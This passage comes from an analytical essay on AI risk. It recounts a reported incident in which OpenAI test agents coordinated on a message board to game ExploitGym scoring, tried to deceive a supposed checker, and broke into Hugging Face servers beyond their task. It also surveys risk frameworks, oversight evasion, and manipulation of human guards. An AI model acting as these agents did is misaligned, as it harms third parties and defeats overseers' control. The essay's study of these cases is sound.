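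It is less clear how well a much weaker model would have done. In a case Anthropic had reported a few months earlier, people directed the work much more closely. That may be because the model was less capable or because the hackers were less organised, and Anthropic provides no comparison that would distinguish between these explanations.

The attack depended on access. The hackers had connected Claude to tools for running commands on other computers, and without those tools Claude could only have given advice. The hackers also needed Anthropic's servers to run Claude, so Anthropic could close their accounts once it had identified them.

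### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills on ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks in which an agent has to break into a piece of software through one particular flaw. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, which were supposed to work separately. Many of them found a way to exchange messages, and some then reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, the model-sharing website, though nobody had asked them to.

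OpenAI let three outside researchers investigate: Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR, which tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies how to control such systems. In *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they found that about 1,200 agents had used an improvised message board, where they posted more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of the agents joined the attack.

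| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | An agent with an impossible task posts a request for help on what becomes the main message board |
| 9 July, morning | A new agent with the same task takes over its notes and begins to assign work to others |
| 10 July, morning | An agent finds working Hugging Face login details on the public internet and shares them |
| 11 July, 04:40 | The same agent gets a Hugging Face server to reveal private information |
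| 11 July, 16:00 | Another agent runs its own commands on a Hugging Face server |
| 12 July, 01:30 | Many agents, including all the main coordinators of the attack, suddenly stop running |
| 13 July | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents |

Once one agent could run commands on a single server, the agents took less than 13 hours to gain administrator access to several groups of machines. OpenAI reports that they ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of source code. In Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026), Hugging Face describes tens of thousands of automated actions over one weekend.

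#### How the agents worked together

A few agents coordinated the attack, assigning others to separate "lanes". Before the attack, the agent that took over the notes on 9 July had organised hundreds of others to look for ways to cheat on the test. It sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active, and the agents that received them often passed on parts of the work. Of the 30 agents that the investigators chose at random, nine had received work that could be traced back to it.

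The agents also agreed on rules for claiming ownership of shared files and vetoing each other's plans. These rules didn't always work. One agent announced a risky plan, gave the others about 40 seconds to object, and went ahead when none did.

Some projects were possible only for a group, because a lone agent, however capable, would have had no one to leave the results to. An agent stopped running when it submitted its answer, so it could never find out how the test had scored it. Several agents with little of their computing budget left arranged for information about the scoring to reach the message board after they had stopped. Others risked ruining their own tasks to run experiments that could help only the rest of the group.

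The agents may have cooperated more easily because they were copies of the same model or of similar ones. Wijk and colleagues often saw agents immediately understand messages that seemed far too short to make sense on their own, and suggest that the agents had enough in common to fill in the gaps. The agents also had the same ideas independently. Two set up message boards within hours of each other, and two invented personal mailboxes.

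But the agents also shared a false belief. According to Greenblatt, within four hours they had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without doing the task. They didn't rely on this, because they had read a paper about the test and concluded that a second program would check how they got their answers. Hundreds of them spent days trying to deceive this second program, but OpenAI had not set one up, so they could have had full marks straight away. As in the example of majority voting among copies, adding more agents did not correct the mistake.

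#### Why they joined

An analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour found that 97 were interested in how the test would be scored. This was the main motive for about 60 of them, while about 30 were mainly looking for solutions to their tasks or for records of other agents' attempts. The investigators didn't have time to carefully check these classifications, which an AI model made. OpenAI instead describes the motive as an attempt to cheat by finding solutions online. In both accounts, the aim was not to damage Hugging Face, and a Hugging Face employee told Fortune (2026) that the agent "wasn't trying to break things".

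The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that the attack was outside their task. One agent called it malicious and stayed out, but more than 90 per cent of the 533 agents then active on the board joined.

#### Would it have happened otherwise?

The two investigations suggest different answers to whether a single slow instance could have done the same. Wijk and colleagues think the group reached several milestones that even a very long-running agent probably couldn't have reached alone. But these milestones mostly concerned cheating on the test rather than breaking into Hugging Face, and Wijk and colleagues admit that some of the cooperation may have been a distraction. OpenAI says one instance of an internal research model was responsible for the main chain of events in the break-in.

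The other agents may have been necessary even if one made the decisive contribution. If each of 700 agents had a one in 300 chance of finding the crucial weakness, any particular agent would almost certainly fail, but the chance that at least one succeeded would be about 90 per cent. Afterwards, the break-in would look like the work of one brilliant agent. A single slow agent might have got in after many more attempts, but Hugging Face would have had much longer to notice it.

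The incident provides little evidence of what a much weaker model could have done. About 95 per cent of the agents in the attack ran on the internal research model, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had already released. The two models are of similar scale, but OpenAI had trained the internal one to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its large share of the attack could reflect that training, or OpenAI may have launched more copies of it. We can't tell without knowing how many agents OpenAI launched on each model. One GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated a break-in that another agent had worked out, which shows how a shared discovery can spread. A much weaker model might have been able to follow instructions for such a break-in, but the group also used previously unknown flaws, which take considerable skill to find.

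The role of access is clearest. The agents all used the same internal store of software, which gave them a place to leave messages and eventually a way to reach the internet. Without it, or something like it, they could not have organised the attack. But OpenAI had not meant to give them most of the access they ended up with. After agents seized control of the store in an earlier test, OpenAI replaced it on 6 July and blocked the route they had used. It restarted its tests on 7 July, and by the next evening agents were exchanging messages again. This is good evidence for the standard argument's claim that capable systems tend to gain affordances, at least when their owners leave them running.

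People could have stopped them earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. For example, a monitoring tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on call advised that there was no need to stop the test.

#### The same model in different circumstances

OpenAI also published comparisons of the same model in different situations. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no model has ever solved, and some of these are probably impossible. These 198 make up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board, so an unsolved task was about 47 times as likely to come up there as a solved one. Agents seem to have looked for help mainly when they couldn't do their assigned tasks.

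Agents were also more likely to use the board when OpenAI allowed them to reason for longer. This comparison is harder to interpret, because longer reasoning makes an agent more capable and also gives it more opportunity to explore.

The largest difference came from the software and instructions around the model. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how often a model tries to break into the systems it runs on during ExploitGym tasks. OpenAI found that the rate of these attempts could fall more than a hundredfold when the model ran with the software and standing instructions used in ChatGPT. OpenAI has an interest in showing that its products are safe, and "could" suggests that this was one of the better results. Even so, measuring the model's intelligence would not reveal this difference.

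The effect of training is harder to separate from the effect of ability. As OpenAI trained one version of the internal model, agents became much more likely to share information in serious, unauthorised ways. OpenAI found that it had sometimes rewarded agents for using tools they weren't supposed to use, so they may have learned a bad habit. But training also makes models more capable, and the published results don't show how much of the increase came from each.

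### A useful job for many fast agents

The investigation itself used many fast agents for a harmless purpose. Wijk and colleagues had six days at OpenAI to study about 1,300 records of agents' actions and reasoning, most of them very long. If each record contained five million tokens, a person reading 250 words a minute for 2,000 hours a year would need about 160 years to read them all. The investigators gave most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol agents, which often managed teams of other agents. By the end, they could process up to 400 million tokens a minute, enough to read that much text in 16 minutes. The investigation used about $400,000 of computing, which OpenAI provided free.

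The agents wrote more than a thousand pages of analysis, but it wasn't very good. One missed a lot of data, and another invented differences between two sets of records. They also tended to adopt the studied agents' point of view, and one didn't clearly say that an attacker had disguised a malicious change as an innocent one. Wijk and colleagues think a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also couldn't rule out that the analysts had deliberately misled them, since copies of the same model had taken part in the attack.

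One slow instance could not have finished this job in six days. The same number of instances of a much weaker model would have read the records just as quickly, but they would probably have made even more mistakes, and people were already struggling to check the work. OpenAI's permission also mattered. There was initially a limit of 40 million tokens a minute, and OpenAI had to turn off safeguards that were stopping the investigators' agents from analysing an attack. The extra speed made the investigation possible, but the quality of the results depended on the agents' judgement and on how much of their work people could check.

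### Which incidents come to light

These cases don't show how often number and speed matter in general, because both make an attack easier to notice. OpenAI's agents used the shared software store so heavily that it stopped working on 4 July, which prompted an investigation. Anthropic says its detection systems were eventually triggered by GTG-1002's sustained activity. A single, very capable agent that worked slowly and avoided attention might never appear in the record.

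Suppose that in one year ten large groups of agents and ten solitary agents break into companies, and defenders notice eight of the groups but only two of the solitary agents. The public record would contain four times as many attacks by groups, even though the two kinds were equally common. People might wrongly conclude that large numbers of agents are the main danger because defenders notice their attacks more often.

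Companies also control much of what outsiders learn. Hugging Face announced the break-in without knowing who was responsible, and The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* notes that OpenAI identified its own models as responsible five days later. OpenAI then chose the dates that the outside investigators could examine, agreed the seven questions they would answer, and could remove confidential information from what they published. The questions did not cover whether the attack belonged to a wider pattern. Wijk and colleagues stand by their findings, but say that concern about discouraging other companies from inviting investigators in affected some of their wording. Anthropic is the only source of the main figures on GTG-1002.

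Incidents also lack a comparison group. Nobody has published how many tests with thousands of agents ended without trouble, or how many hackers used Claude against 30 targets and failed to get into any. The Decoder reports that METR wants future investigators to trace misbehaviour to particular stages of a model's training and find out whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months.

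Researchers could answer some of the remaining questions by building a sealed copy of the systems involved and rerunning the same tasks, first with one agent at a time, then with a weaker model, and then without the shared software store. But OpenAI has encrypted the internal model that carried out most of the attack and withdrawn it from research, so even its own researchers can't run this experiment with that model.

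## Schemes for analysing risk by property

The attack on Hugging Face involved capable models, hundreds of running copies, training in persistence, and access that OpenAI had not meant to give. An intelligence score would have measured only how capable the models were. Researchers have proposed schemes that divide AI risk into separate properties. Seven of these, published between 2020 and 2025, differ in which properties they include and how large a role they give general intelligence.

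### Starting from the effect or from the causes

Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, define the danger by its effect. They call an AI system *prepotent* if deploying it would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, including through farming and industry, and if people could not then stop or reverse the change even if everyone alive worked together. A prepotent system could in principle be good for us, and they call it misaligned only if people could not survive its effects. They expect most prepotent systems to be misaligned unless developers take great care, because people need air, water, food and temperatures within narrow limits, while machines can work in places where people could not survive unaided, such as Mars.

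"AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety" names three abilities that might each be enough to make a system prepotent. The first is "technological autonomy", which means outdoing the combined efforts of the world's best scientists and engineers. The second is replicating and using up resources faster than people can respond. The third is "social acumen", which means being able to manipulate whole nations into giving up control. The paper illustrates replication with a virus that kills a much larger organism. The virus isn't more intelligent than its host in any natural sense, and only has to get past the immune system.

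Critch and Krueger deliberately avoid starting from superintelligence. They argue that a system could threaten human survival without all the skills in Bostrom's definition, and that his reasons for thinking a superintelligence would be unstoppable assume it behaves more or less like a rational agent. But their scheme still includes great intelligence as one of several routes to the same result, since technological autonomy is close to what most people mean by superintelligence.

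Joseph Carlsmith, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, starts from causes instead. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, is concerned with systems that have three properties together:

- *Advanced capability*: the system outperforms the best humans at some tasks that bring significant power today, such as scientific research, military strategy, hacking or persuasion.
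- *Agentic planning*: it makes and carries out plans in pursuit of objectives, using a model of the world.
- *Strategic awareness*: that model is good enough to represent what would follow from gaining or keeping power over people.

Carlsmith needs all three properties because he is worried about systems that seek power as a means to something else. A system that doesn't plan won't pursue means to an end. A system without strategic awareness can't recognise that more computing power or freedom from being switched off would help it, and if it lacks advanced capability, its attempts to gain power probably wouldn't matter much. AlphaGo, the program that beat the world's best Go players, plans but lacks strategic awareness, because its model of the world covers only the board. Writing an excellent business plan on request doesn't by itself make a language model a planner, because the model may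 not be choosing its words to advance any objective of its own.

He uses "intelligence" as a label for a loose cluster of abilities, including planning, learning and communicating, and says that very little in his argument depends on the term. His first condition requires superiority at some powerful tasks rather than at everything, and many smaller systems working together could meet it. He set this threshold low on purpose, so some systems that meet it may not be very threatening. He has not heard of a capability threshold that is both necessary and sufficient for danger, and doubts that one exists.

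### Agency as a rival to intelligence

Carlsmith lists planning separately from capability, which raises the possibility of building one without the other. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) proposes doing this. It divides agency into intelligence (the ability to acquire and use knowledge), affordances and goal-directedness, and argues that an AI agent is dangerous only if it has all three. A person with locked-in syndrome, for example, is conscious but paralysed, and so may be extremely intelligent but lack the affordances to act on the world.

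Goal-directedness here means preferring one outcome to another when everything else is equal. A chess program prefers winning to losing. A program that sorts photographs into cats and dogs prefers neither answer if it has learned only to give accurate probabilities. It would acquire a preference if its designers arbitrarily gave cats twice as much weight as dogs.

Bengio and colleagues want to build a system, "Scientist AI", with two parts. One generates explanations of the available data and estimates how probable each is. The other uses these explanations to estimate the probability that a given answer to a question is true. If a chemist asked whether a new drug would damage the liver, the system might return 12 per cent. Given the data and the explanations, there is only one correct probability, so a perfectly trained system could not choose a number for its effect on the chemist. Real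 training only approximates this, and they treat the remaining errors as an important part of the research. A forecast can also influence what it predicts, for instance by discouraging one party's voters. To prevent this, Bengio and colleagues suggest having the system answer as if it did not exist.

Greater intelligence in an AI can make people safer. Bengio and colleagues want to use Scientist AI as a guardrail that estimates how much harm an agent's next action might do and blocks the action if the risk is too high. They say the guardrail must be at least as cognitively capable as the agent, or the agent may get round it. Someone who judged risk by intelligence alone would therefore rate the guardrail at least as dangerous as the agent.

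Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that it would be easy to turn their system, Scientist AI, into an agent. A user could write a program that repeatedly queries it about what an agent would do next to reach some goal, carries out each answer and reports the result. The user would supply the goal, the program the affordances, and Scientist AI the intelligence. Bengio and colleagues would rely on guardrails, security and law to prevent this, so intelligence and agency would stay separate only as long as the people in charge of the system wanted to keep them separate.

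Carlsmith gives reasons to expect that many AI systems will have planning and strategic awareness. These abilities are useful for many of the tasks people want done, and training a planner may be the most efficient way to get them done. But he also notes that translating a text or classifying a protein doesn't seem to need planning, and that specialised systems may need less of it than general ones. If tools can do nearly everything that agents can, as Grace suggested about image generators, society gives up little by avoiding agents. Nobody yet knows how much it would give up by avoiding them for a task such as running a company.

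Agency explains better than intelligence why an AI might try to take power, since a system with no goals has nothing to gain from power. Agency explains misuse less well, because the person misusing the system provides the goal. Someone who wants to build a biological weapon can ask a purely predictive system which method is most likely to work and then follow its answer. Bengio and colleagues list this as a danger of their own proposal.

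The physicist Anthony Aguirre (2025) argues in *Keep the Future Human* that AI is most dangerous when it combines high autonomy (independence of action), high generality (breadth of tasks) and high intelligence (competence at those tasks). He thinks people can govern systems with only one or two of these properties. For example, a program that predicts the shapes of proteins may be superhuman at that task, but it does nothing else. Aguirre would make developers of systems with all three properties strictly liable, meaning they would have to pay for harm even if they had been careful. He would exempt developers of more limited systems from strict liability.

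His scheme separates competence from breadth, whereas Legg and Hutter's formula for universal intelligence combines them. This is useful in practice because a developer can narrow a system's range without making it worse at its main job, and a law can treat a highly competent specialised system differently from a highly competent general one.

### Profiles, tests and permissions

An overlap gives a regulator a region to watch but doesn't distinguish much between the systems outside it. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead profiles each system on four dimensions: autonomy, efficacy (roughly, how much a system can affect the world), goal complexity and generality. The dimensions come from a comparison of seven computer science definitions of an AI agent, and each has several levels. The autonomy levels are adapted from the scale that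 engineers use for self-driving cars, which begins with a person doing all the driving.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade agents because they think uniform rules would burden harmless ones and let dangerous ones through. They profile AlphaGo, ChatGPT-3.5, Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools, and Waymo's self-driving car. These systems would be hard to rank on a single scale of danger. A Waymo car can kill a pedestrian but can do little except drive, while ChatGPT-3.5 could discuss almost any subject but could affect the world only through what its readers did. Intelligence is not one of the four dimensions, though a system presumably needs some to score highly on goal complexity or generality.

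*Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) contains what is probably the most influential list for developers deciding whether to release a model. It has nine capabilities: hacking, deception, persuasion and manipulation, political strategy, acquiring weapons, long-term planning, developing AI, situational awareness, and self-proliferation, which includes escaping, earning money and running other AI systems. Shevlane and colleagues chose capabilities that could contribute to harm on the scale of tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and left out abilities useful for almost everything, such as understanding text.

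They want developers to test a model's propensities as well as its capabilities. Judging by capabilities alone, they take a cautious line: developers should treat a model as highly dangerous if it is capable enough to cause extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues the wrong goals. An appendix lists features of the deployment that also affect risk, including how many agents run at once, which tools they have and how closely the developer monitors them.

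Stix and colleagues (2025) go furthest from intelligence. According to Uuk and colleagues, Stix's team sets aside capabilities and propensities because researchers understand too little about how these lead to loss of control, and instead analyses permissions, affordances and deployment context. This is close to Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on power. Stix's team also grades loss of control by how severe the consequences are and how hard they are to interrupt. Loss of control is "bounded" if the consequences are severe but people can still interrupt them, and "strict" if they are severe and persistent. The strict form is close to Critch and Krueger's idea of an effect that nobody can stop.

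The table compares the schemes' main lists. "Partly" means that a broader item or a secondary list covers the property. "No" means only that the property isn't listed, since most of these works discuss other properties outside their lists.

| Scheme | Copying | Speed | Persuasion | Agency | Access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Critch and Krueger | Yes | Partly | Yes | No | No |
| Carlsmith | No | No | Partly | Yes | No |
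| Shevlane and colleagues | Yes | No | Yes | Partly | Partly |
| Aguirre | No | No | No | Yes | No |
| Bengio and colleagues | No | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Kasirzadeh and Gabriel | No | No | No | Yes | Partly |
| Stix and colleagues | No | No | No | No | Yes |

None of the seven lists includes speed of thought and action. Critch and Krueger include only the speed of replication. Aguirre mentions in a note that AI systems can run faster with more hardware, and he wants legal limits on the computation used to run them, partly so that they can't operate too quickly. But a system's speed doesn't affect where it falls among his three properties. Leaving speed off the lists is a serious omission, because AI's lead over champion debaters disappeared when researchers made it write as slowly and briefly as the debaters did.

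### Ten thousand copies or one abler model

In the earlier example, a company has ten thousand copies of a modest model, and a laboratory has one far more capable model that can only print text for two researchers. Suppose the copies are coding agents about as good as an average programmer, with credentials to rent and control cloud servers. Neither system has done anything wrong so far.

On Carlsmith's definition, the laboratory's model is the one to worry about. It clearly has advanced capability, and probably understands what power would make possible. Its lack of tools doesn't exclude it, because Carlsmith allows that a system that can only answer questions may still be an agent. We don't yet know whether it makes plans to further its own objectives. The coding agents do make plans, but they don't outperform the best humans at anything that brings great power. Carlsmith would count them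 as one system if they worked together, but ten thousand average programmers are not obviously better at hacking or strategy than the world's best specialists. Access matters only later in his argument, when he considers what happens after people deploy such systems.

Under Bengio and colleagues' three pillars, the coding agents rank first, at least for now. They have moderate intelligence, extensive affordances and goals that the company has given them. The laboratory's model has far more intelligence, but hardly any affordances and perhaps no goals. It does have some affordances, because Bengio and colleagues count the ability to influence human operators as one. If the researchers typed its suggestions into a connected computer and reported the results, the model could act through them. At five minutes a step, a hundred-step plan would take them more than eight hours, and they could stop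 at any point.

Under Shevlane and colleagues' scheme, either system could seem more dangerous, depending on whether one uses the capability tests or the deployment list. The laboratory's model would probably do better on most of the nine capability tests, so under the cautious rule its developer should treat it as highly dangerous. The coding agents would look riskier on the deployment list, which covers the number of agents, their tools and how long they can act without a person.

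These rankings conflict less than they appear to, because they assess different risks. Carlsmith asks which kinds of system could eventually disempower humanity, while the deployment list covers what could go wrong now with a particular setup. If the laboratory gave its model the same cloud credentials as the agents and a long project to work on, the model would rank first, or at least level with the agents, under all three schemes. If the company instead cancelled the agents' credentials, they would be much less dangerous. The laboratory's more capable model keeps its skill at breaking into servers even when disconnected, so it would be dangerous again as soon as someone connected it.

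### Measuring and limiting one property at a time

These schemes are practical because developers can test for many of the properties. Google's *Gemini* (2023) report cites Shevlane and colleagues and describes separate tests of hacking, persuasion, self-proliferation and knowledge relevant to weapons. The models solved some entry-level hacking challenges but struggled when they had to explore and plan for longer, and agents built on them were not close to succeeding at most of the self-proliferation tasks. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes 50 hacking challenges from the security company Irregular. Its "Limited" rating is for a model that causes no material shift in the balance between attackers and defenders.

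Each property also suggests its own safeguard. Bengio and colleagues mention narrowing an AI's knowledge to one field, restricting its actions, limiting how far ahead it plans, and having another AI check what it does. A company worried about the number of copies can run fewer, and one worried about speed can limit the computation each copy uses. A developer can't tell from a high intelligence score which of these safeguards to choose, and might weaken a model that would have been safe with access to fewer systems.

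Some properties are much easier to measure than others. A company can count the copies of a system it is running and look up the permissions it has given them, but agency is harder to measure. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel say that the field has no standard way to classify or measure autonomy, and Carlsmith can't tell whether AlphaStar, a program that plays the strategy game StarCraft, plans in his sense. Uuk and colleagues graded the existing evidence on dangerous properties, mostly as "weakly plausible" or worse. Someone who abandons intelligence because it is vague may therefore end up relying on a property that is just as hard to define or measure.

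### Capabilities nobody thought of

A list can protect people only against the dangers it includes. Shevlane and colleagues say that theirs is not exhaustive and that every route to extreme harm is hard to anticipate, especially for highly capable models that might find creative strategies. People may also not know what an existing model can do. GPT-3 had been available for many months before researchers showed that prompting it to write out its reasoning greatly improved its performance. A test run before that discovery would have underestimated what the same model could do.

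How much an incomplete list matters depends on whether anyone is looking for the gap. Suppose there are ten independent routes to some disaster, each with a 5 per cent chance of happening. The chance of at least one is

$$1 - 0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$$

If analysts think of nine routes and safeguards cut the chance of each to 0.5 per cent, the total falls to

$$1 - 0.995^{9} \times 0.95 \approx 0.09$$

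Working through the list has removed more than three quarters of the risk, and most of what remains comes from the route that nobody considered. That is a good result if the disasters are accidents. But an intelligent opponent that finds nine routes blocked will look for a tenth, and the chance that it takes that route may rise well above 5 per cent.

Defenders of the property approach can reply that the danger should be defined by its effect, as Critch and Krueger do, so that an overlooked capability still counts if it makes a system unstoppable. But developers can't test for prepotence directly without risking it, and in one of the disasters Critch and Krueger describe, nobody recognises that a system is prepotent before it is deployed. Alternatively, defenders can rely on tests of particular capabilities, which are safer to run but are bound to leave something out.

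They can also restrict access without having a complete list of abilities. A system with no network connection can't use hacking skills over the network, whether or not anyone knows it has them. This is a good reason to analyse permissions, as Stix and colleagues do. But lists of permissions can have gaps too. For example, OpenAI's agents left messages for each other in a store of software, and a conversation with a guard also connects a system to the outside world.

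### Properties that multiply each other

Separate scores can also hide how properties work together. Suppose that a group of agents makes n attempts to break into companies, that a share a of the attempts reach a vulnerable system, and that a share p of those succeed. The expected number of break-ins is

$$H = n \times a \times p$$

With 1,000 attempts, of which 1 per cent reach a vulnerable system and 1 per cent of those succeed, H is 0.1. If one team then triples the number of attempts by running more copies, another triples the share that reach a vulnerable system, and a third trains the model until it succeeds three times as often, H rises to 2.7. Each team can truthfully report that its change only tripled the risk, but together the changes multiplied it by 27.

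Because the factors multiply, removing one property can also greatly reduce the risk. If a is zero, there are no break-ins however many copies are running. Similarly, Bengio and colleagues argue that dangerous agency requires all three pillars, and Carlsmith requires all his conditions to hold together. But these properties come in degrees, and a very small amount of access can still be dangerous when the other factors are very large. Simple multiplication is also not always right, since copies may all make the same mistake.

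Shevlane and colleagues expect the riskiest situations to combine several dangerous capabilities, and call for research into which combinations are worst. This would be a large project, because nine capabilities form 502 combinations of two or more, including 36 pairs, before anyone varies the number of agents or their tools. Testing complete systems avoids some of this work, because each system already combines capabilities. Shevlane and colleagues recommend testing models both with and without additions such as tools, which would show how much difference the tools make. But results for one complete system may not apply after its owner adds another tool or runs ten times as many copies.

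A general intelligence score has the same weakness, so interactions between properties are a reason to study them together rather than return to a single ranking.

### Acquiring the missing properties

Defenders of the concept of intelligence can reply that the properties are less independent than these schemes imply. Aguirre notes that an increase in one of the capabilities he discusses typically comes with increases in others. A sufficiently general system might also acquire whatever it lacks, for example by persuading people to give it access, using that access to earn money, and spending the money on running more copies. Critch and Krueger suggest that a technologically autonomous system might build other AI systems that are prepotent. If so, the laboratory's isolated model is missing only the first step, and its present lack of copies or credentials gives little reassurance.

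A system doesn't need to have every skill itself. Shevlane and colleagues point out that a user, another AI system or a hired worker can supply a missing capability. A model may therefore be able to get a person to do what it can't. When the Alignment Research Center tested GPT-4, researchers used the model to write deceptive messages to a worker on TaskRabbit, a website where people hire others for small jobs.

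People who prefer to analyse separate properties can answer that this process depends on those properties too. A system needs persuasive skill to talk people into giving it access, earning money and renting servers are parts of self-proliferation, and a system without goals has no reason to begin. Each step also takes time and gives people a chance to notice. General ability therefore makes a system more likely to overcome an obstacle, but the obstacles still affect whether and how quickly it succeeds.

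This answer works best when analysts know which steps to expect. If a model can't persuade the guards, it might hide instructions in code they plan to use, and analysts who score persuasion and coding separately would not predict the switch. The ability to substitute one method for another is a large part of what people mean by general intelligence. It should be part of the analysis even if nobody uses it to rank every system. Aguirre's scheme and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's both include something like it under the name "generality".

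### General ability as a forecast

The two ideas can be combined. A developer could use general ability to forecast when dangerous properties are likely to appear, and use measurements of those properties, together with access and the number of copies, to estimate the risk. Shevlane and colleagues provide some support for using general ability as a forecast. They say that results on dangerous-capability tests will often correlate with a model's overall capability. They treat this correlation as a hazard, because a company that saw a competitor's test results could learn that it was falling behind and cut back on safety to catch up. They also advise developers to study weaker models before a large training run and try to predict how the new one will do.

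In an invented example, 20 out of 100 models have high general scores. Of those 20, 16 are dangerously good at hacking, compared with 8 of the other 80. A tester is therefore eight times as likely to find dangerous hacking skill in a model with a high general score as in one of the rest (80 per cent compared with 10). The forecast helps a tester with limited time decide where to start, but a tester who stops after those 20 will miss a third of the dangerous models.

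Forecasts based on a general score are least reliable when developers can train a property separately, as Hackenburg and colleagues did with persuasion. They can also fail when a capability appears only above a certain scale, because weaker models show no sign of it. A rising general score is still a good reason to test a model sooner. But a model trained to sell things is worth testing for persuasion even if its score is low, and the permissions of ten thousand mediocre agents are worth checking too.

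## Which properties company policies and laws use

Under most company policies and laws now in force, a model's general ability, or the amount of computation used to train it, determines whether anyone has to examine it closely. Tests of particular capabilities then determine which safeguards it needs. The number of copies, their speed and what they can access usually matter only later, if at all.

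The leading companies wrote their frameworks voluntarily, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* describes such frameworks as a foundation for the laws of California, New York and the European Union.

### OpenAI: three capabilities, without persuasion

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has three "Tracked Categories": biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. Each has two thresholds, High and Critical. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, a model is Critical in cybersecurity if, "with the right tools and access", it can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. In September 2026, Astra became the first model to receive this rating.

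Under the condition about tools and access, OpenAI rates a model by what it could do if somebody gave it both. A brilliant model on an isolated machine could therefore be rated Critical, while ten thousand mediocre agents with passwords to a company's servers probably would not be. This makes sense when a developer is deciding what to release, because it can't foresee what access customers will give the model, but it makes less sense for agents the developer runs itself, whose permissions it can look up.

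The rating determines which safeguards OpenAI needs. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a High rating in biology and chemistry triggers security controls and, before an external release, safeguards against misuse. Only the cybersecurity category triggers safeguards against misalignment. These safeguards apply to large-scale internal deployment, so the number of copies matters somewhat, but only once a model has passed the capability threshold.

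OpenAI also tracked persuasion until April 2025, when it moved persuasion outside its Preparedness Framework (*Updating our Preparedness Framework*). It now relies on its Model Spec (written rules for how its models should behave), restrictions on political campaigning and lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) described the change as a decision to stop treating mass manipulation as a critical risk.

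The framework's new entry conditions suggest the reason. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI updates risk framework to assess advanced AI capabilities*, a danger must be plausible, measurable, severe, novel, and either immediate or irreversible. Persuasion is measurable, as the experiments with British volunteers show. It meets the last condition less clearly, because the changes of opinion in those experiments shrank within months. But that condition is a poor fit for the case that matters most in the standard argument, in which an isolated model persuades a guard to connect it to the internet. The guard may regret it the next day, when it's too late. Restrictions on political customers wouldn't help in that case either, but the Model Spec might, if training reliably made the model follow it.

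OpenAI's policy gives self-replication a lower status than hacking. It lists "Autonomous Replication and Adaptation" and "Long-range Autonomy" as Research Categories, for which OpenAI is still developing threat models and tests. These categories have no thresholds that trigger safeguards.

Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting the framework (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). OpenAI was still using the same two levels in November, when it rated a specialised hacking model Critical and offered it only to vetted customers (CNA: *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*).

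### Google DeepMind: persuasion as a capability

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), now in version 3.1, uses "Critical Capability Levels". To set one, Google identifies a way a model could cause severe harm and asks what minimum capabilities the model would need to do so. The levels cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber attack; harmful manipulation; and machine-learning research.

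Google added manipulation to its list in September 2025, five months after OpenAI removed persuasion. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) announced the change in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*. A model reaches the manipulation level if it can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" and this could reasonably be expected to add to harm on a severe scale. Google calls the level exploratory. It recommends against very costly security for such models because the harm would develop slowly and society could defend itself. Persuasion might fail OpenAI's conditions on similar grounds, but Google treats them as reasons for lighter protection rather than for leaving manipulation out.

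Google considers a model's general ability before assessing it against any of these levels. The framework covers models whose general capabilities approach or exceed those of Google's other models. When Google produces a new version of a model, it uses general benchmarks, among other things, to decide whether to repeat the dangerous-capability tests. This is the forecasting use of general ability described in the previous section.

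In April 2026, Google added lower "Tracked Capability Levels", including one for stealth and situational awareness. A model reaches this level when it understands its circumstances and can evade basic oversight well enough that Google can't rule out the model "significantly undermining human control". Google then periodically assesses the risk, considering the model's propensities and how Google uses it internally.

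The number of copies and what they can access matter mainly after a model reaches one of these levels. Google may then count a small, private deployment as less risky than a large public one, and it may respond to misalignment risks by "limiting affordances". If a model reaches none of the levels, Google deems its risk acceptable for further development and deployment. Ten thousand copies of a modest coding agent could therefore be deemed acceptable whatever servers they controlled, although Google's ordinary security rules would still apply.

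Google has to repeat its main assessment only if the model has improved, so running a hundred times as many agents wouldn't by itself require a new one. Google partly allows for quantity by giving models extra computation and tools during tests. This helps to estimate what a determined attacker could get from a model, but it doesn't track how many copies are running.

Google also makes most of these judgements itself. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* considers the update an improvement but criticises its limited external accountability and thin governance section.

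### Anthropic: capability or usage

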